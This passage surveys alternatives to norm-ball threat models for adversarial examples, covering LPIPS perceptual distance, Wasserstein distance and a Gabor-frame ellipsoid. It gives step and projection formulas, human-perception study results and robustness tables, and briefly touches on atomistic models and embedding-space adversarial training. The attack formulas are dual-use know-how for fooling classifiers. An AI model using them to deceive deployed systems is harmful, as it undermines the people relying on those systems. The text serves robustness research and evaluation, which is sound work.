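In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested the same recolouring attack and five others on 346 people, who rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). The recoloured images averaged −1.67, compared with 0.92 for real ones. Even the least noticeable of the six attacks averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for real images. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained network, which may have required larger changes than in 2019. The attack that people found most obvious came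 first in the combined ranking from automatic quality scores, so those scores were a poor substitute for human ratings.

The other option is to keep a centre and a radius but measure distance differently.

### A learned perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measure distance inside a neural network. They use LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which works as follows:

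1. Run both images through an image classifier and record the activations, which are the outputs of its layers.
2. Rescale the activations at each position to an l_2 length of 1, and adjust for the size of the layer.
3. Join all the activations for an image x into one long vector, φ(x).
4. Take the l_2 distance between the two vectors.

The allowed set is a ball in the space of activations, but it has an irregular shape in the space of pixels. To find the steepest step, Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the change in φ by Jδ, where the matrix J lists how fast each activation changes with each pixel. For a step of length η, the best choice is:

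δ = η · (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / √(gᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g)

Suppose an image has two pixels with equal gradients, g = (1, 1), and the first pixel affects the activations twice as strongly, so that J has 2 and 1 on its diagonal. With η = 1, the step is (0.22, 0.89). The attack moves the second pixel four times as far because the same change there alters the activations less. An l_2 step would move both by 0.71.

For an ImageNet image, JᵀJ has more than 22 billion entries, so the attack approximates the step. Projection is even harder because the allowed set is not convex and has no simple projection formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate that too. Their strongest attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), searches with a penalty that applies only outside the allowed set, much like Carlini and Wagner's.

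In a test of LPIPS against human vision, people saw two images for a second each and said whether they were the same, giving about 14,000 judgements. Across seven attacks at three strengths each, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. This correlation is strong, but it compares averages for whole attacks, so it is weaker evidence about individual images. Sen and colleagues had found that distances between network features matched human perception poorly. On the macaw, people noticed random red dots at a feature distance of 1.8, but a PGD perturbation only at 13.6. Sen and colleagues used a single layer of a different network, which may explain the disagreement.

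LPIPS can at least distinguish between adversarial images that share an l_infinity radius. At a radius of 8/255, the adversarial images in *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, have an average LPIPS distance of 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.07. *RAID* avoids calling the changes imperceptible.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained networks on samples from LPIPS balls and tested them on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes. The last column counts images that survived l_infinity, l_2, JPEG-based, spatial and recolouring attacks:

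| Trained against | l_infinity attack | Spatial attack | Recolouring attack | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity attacks | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| l_2 attacks | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| LPIPS attacks | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

Training with LPIPS made the network robust to a much broader range of attacks, though somewhat less robust to l_infinity attacks. However, LPA reduced its accuracy to 2.4%, so it was far from robust in the kind of ball used to train it.

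### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two images is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving brightness between pixels, where work is the amount of brightness moved times how far it moves. If the total brightness is 1, shifting the striped picture by one pixel gives a distance of 1, however thin the stripes are. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) found that this distance grows roughly in proportion to the size of common real-world changes, while l_2 distance does not.

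Sen and colleagues rejected a version of the Wasserstein distance as a match for human vision. But their version reduced each image to a one-dimensional histogram, so the result does not show how well the two-dimensional distance matches human vision.

Moving a unit of brightness from pixel i to pixel j raises the linear approximation of the loss by g_j − g_i and costs the distance between them, d_ij. The steepest step therefore sends the brightness of pixel i to the pixel j with the largest value of:

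g_j − g_i − λ · d_ij

The number λ is the penalty per unit of distance, set so that the total work equals the radius. If the gradient is −2 at a pixel, 4 at its neighbour and 7 at a pixel three places away, moving intensity from the first pixel to its neighbour gains 6 per unit of work, while moving it to the farther pixel gains only 3.

Projecting onto a Wasserstein ball requires a table of how much brightness moves from each pixel to every other. For an MNIST digit, the full table has 784² = 614,656 entries. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) approximates the projection by repeatedly rescaling the table's rows and columns while adjusting a multiplier to keep the result within the ball's radius.

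According to *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the images this method produces lie well inside the ball, which makes the attack much weaker. Clipping after an l_1 projection also leaves part of the radius unused. The paper proposes a more accurate projection and a Frank-Wolfe attack, which needs no projection onto the ball.

### A frame-based ellipsoid

Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, describe a perturbation by the wave patterns it contains. They use a Gabor frame, a collection of short ripples with different positions and frequencies. The frame has more ripples than the image has values, so the ripples overlap.

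To measure δ, they compute how strongly it matches each ripple and take a weighted sum of the squared results, giving less weight to ripples that largely duplicate others. In terms of pixels, the limit becomes:

δᵀMδ ≤ ε²

The matrix M depends on the ripples and their weights. The allowed set is an ellipsoid, which is longer in some directions than in others. The steepest step has the same formula as for LPIPS, with M in place of JᵀJ. But M is the same for every image and every step, so the set is convex and the projection of a point outside it has a formula:

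δ′ = (I + 2λM)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is the one number that puts the result on the surface. If M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and ε is 1, the perturbation (1, 1) projects to (0.36, 0.69). Because M links the pixels, this attack must solve for all of them together, while the l_infinity attack clips each pixel separately.

Kouni and colleagues made adversarial images on one network and tested them on others. The table gives the average share that fooled the other networks:

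| Networks | Frame-based attack | AutoAttack | Fourier-based PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.5% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, robust | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 96.5% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, robust | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |

The other two attacks used l_infinity balls of radius 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. To make the comparison fair, Kouni and colleagues gave the ellipsoid the same volume as the ball, but sets of equal volume can allow changes that are not equally visible. If M treated all directions alike, matching volumes would give an l_2 ball of radius 0.84 on CIFAR-100, well above the usual 0.5. AutoAttack is also designed to find errors in the network it attacks, not to make images that fool other networks. The results therefore do not show that the ellipsoid attack is stronger for the same visible change.

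Kouni and colleagues judge visual quality by SSIM, without a study of human viewers. They chose Gabor frames partly for their links to human vision, but the ellipsoid has the same shape around every image. A given perturbation therefore has the same length on clear sky as on gravel, so this distance cannot account for masking, the effect by which texture hides a change. LPIPS can, at least in principle, because J depends on the image.

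### Atoms and language models

Norm balls also limit changes to inputs that are not images. *Attacks Overview*, the guide to the software package mlff_attack, describes using FGSM, BIM and PGD to change the positions of atoms. The radius is then a physical length, so people can compare it with the length of a chemical bond. With an l_infinity radius of 0.05 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), each coordinate changes by at most 0.05 ångström and each atom moves by at most 0.087 ångström.

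Norm distance can still be a poor measure of similarity. Moving a whole molecule by one ångström puts it far outside the ball without changing its shape, while a small movement that stretches a stiff bond can change the molecule's energy substantially.

Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, but a language model converts each piece of text into a vector, which can be changed slightly. Some forms of adversarial training perturb these vectors, or the vectors in later layers, within a norm ball and train the model to behave well at the worst point found. Most points in such a ball correspond to no actual text, so nobody can check their labels by reading them. How large a given radius is also depends on the model, because a change of length 1 is large relative to vectors of length 2 but tiny relative to vectors of length 200.

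### Why testers keep the norm ball

Any two testers who compute the l_p distance between the same two images get the same answer. An LPIPS distance also depends on the network used to compute it. In one version of Laidlaw and colleagues' training method, that network is the one being trained, so the distance between two images changes during training.

The ball is also easy to search. Projection onto an l_infinity ball only requires clipping, and following gradients usually leads to high losses. Gradients were much less useful for rotations and shifts. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps left 62.7% accuracy, while trying ten random transformations left 20.1% and the full grid left 2.8%. Engstrom and colleagues could use a grid because a rotation and shift has only three parameters, whereas a grid over 3,072 pixel values would be too large to search.

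The simple shape of a norm ball also makes it easier to prove that a classifier is robust. An l_infinity ball gives each pixel a range of values, and a program can follow those ranges through the classifier's layers to bound its scores. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure distance, so a proof has to account for that network as well as the classifier.

A misclassification inside the ball still counts as an error if the image still shows the same thing, even though real attackers need not stay inside the ball, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out. But a network that passes every test inside the ball may still fail when someone moves a digit by three pixels.
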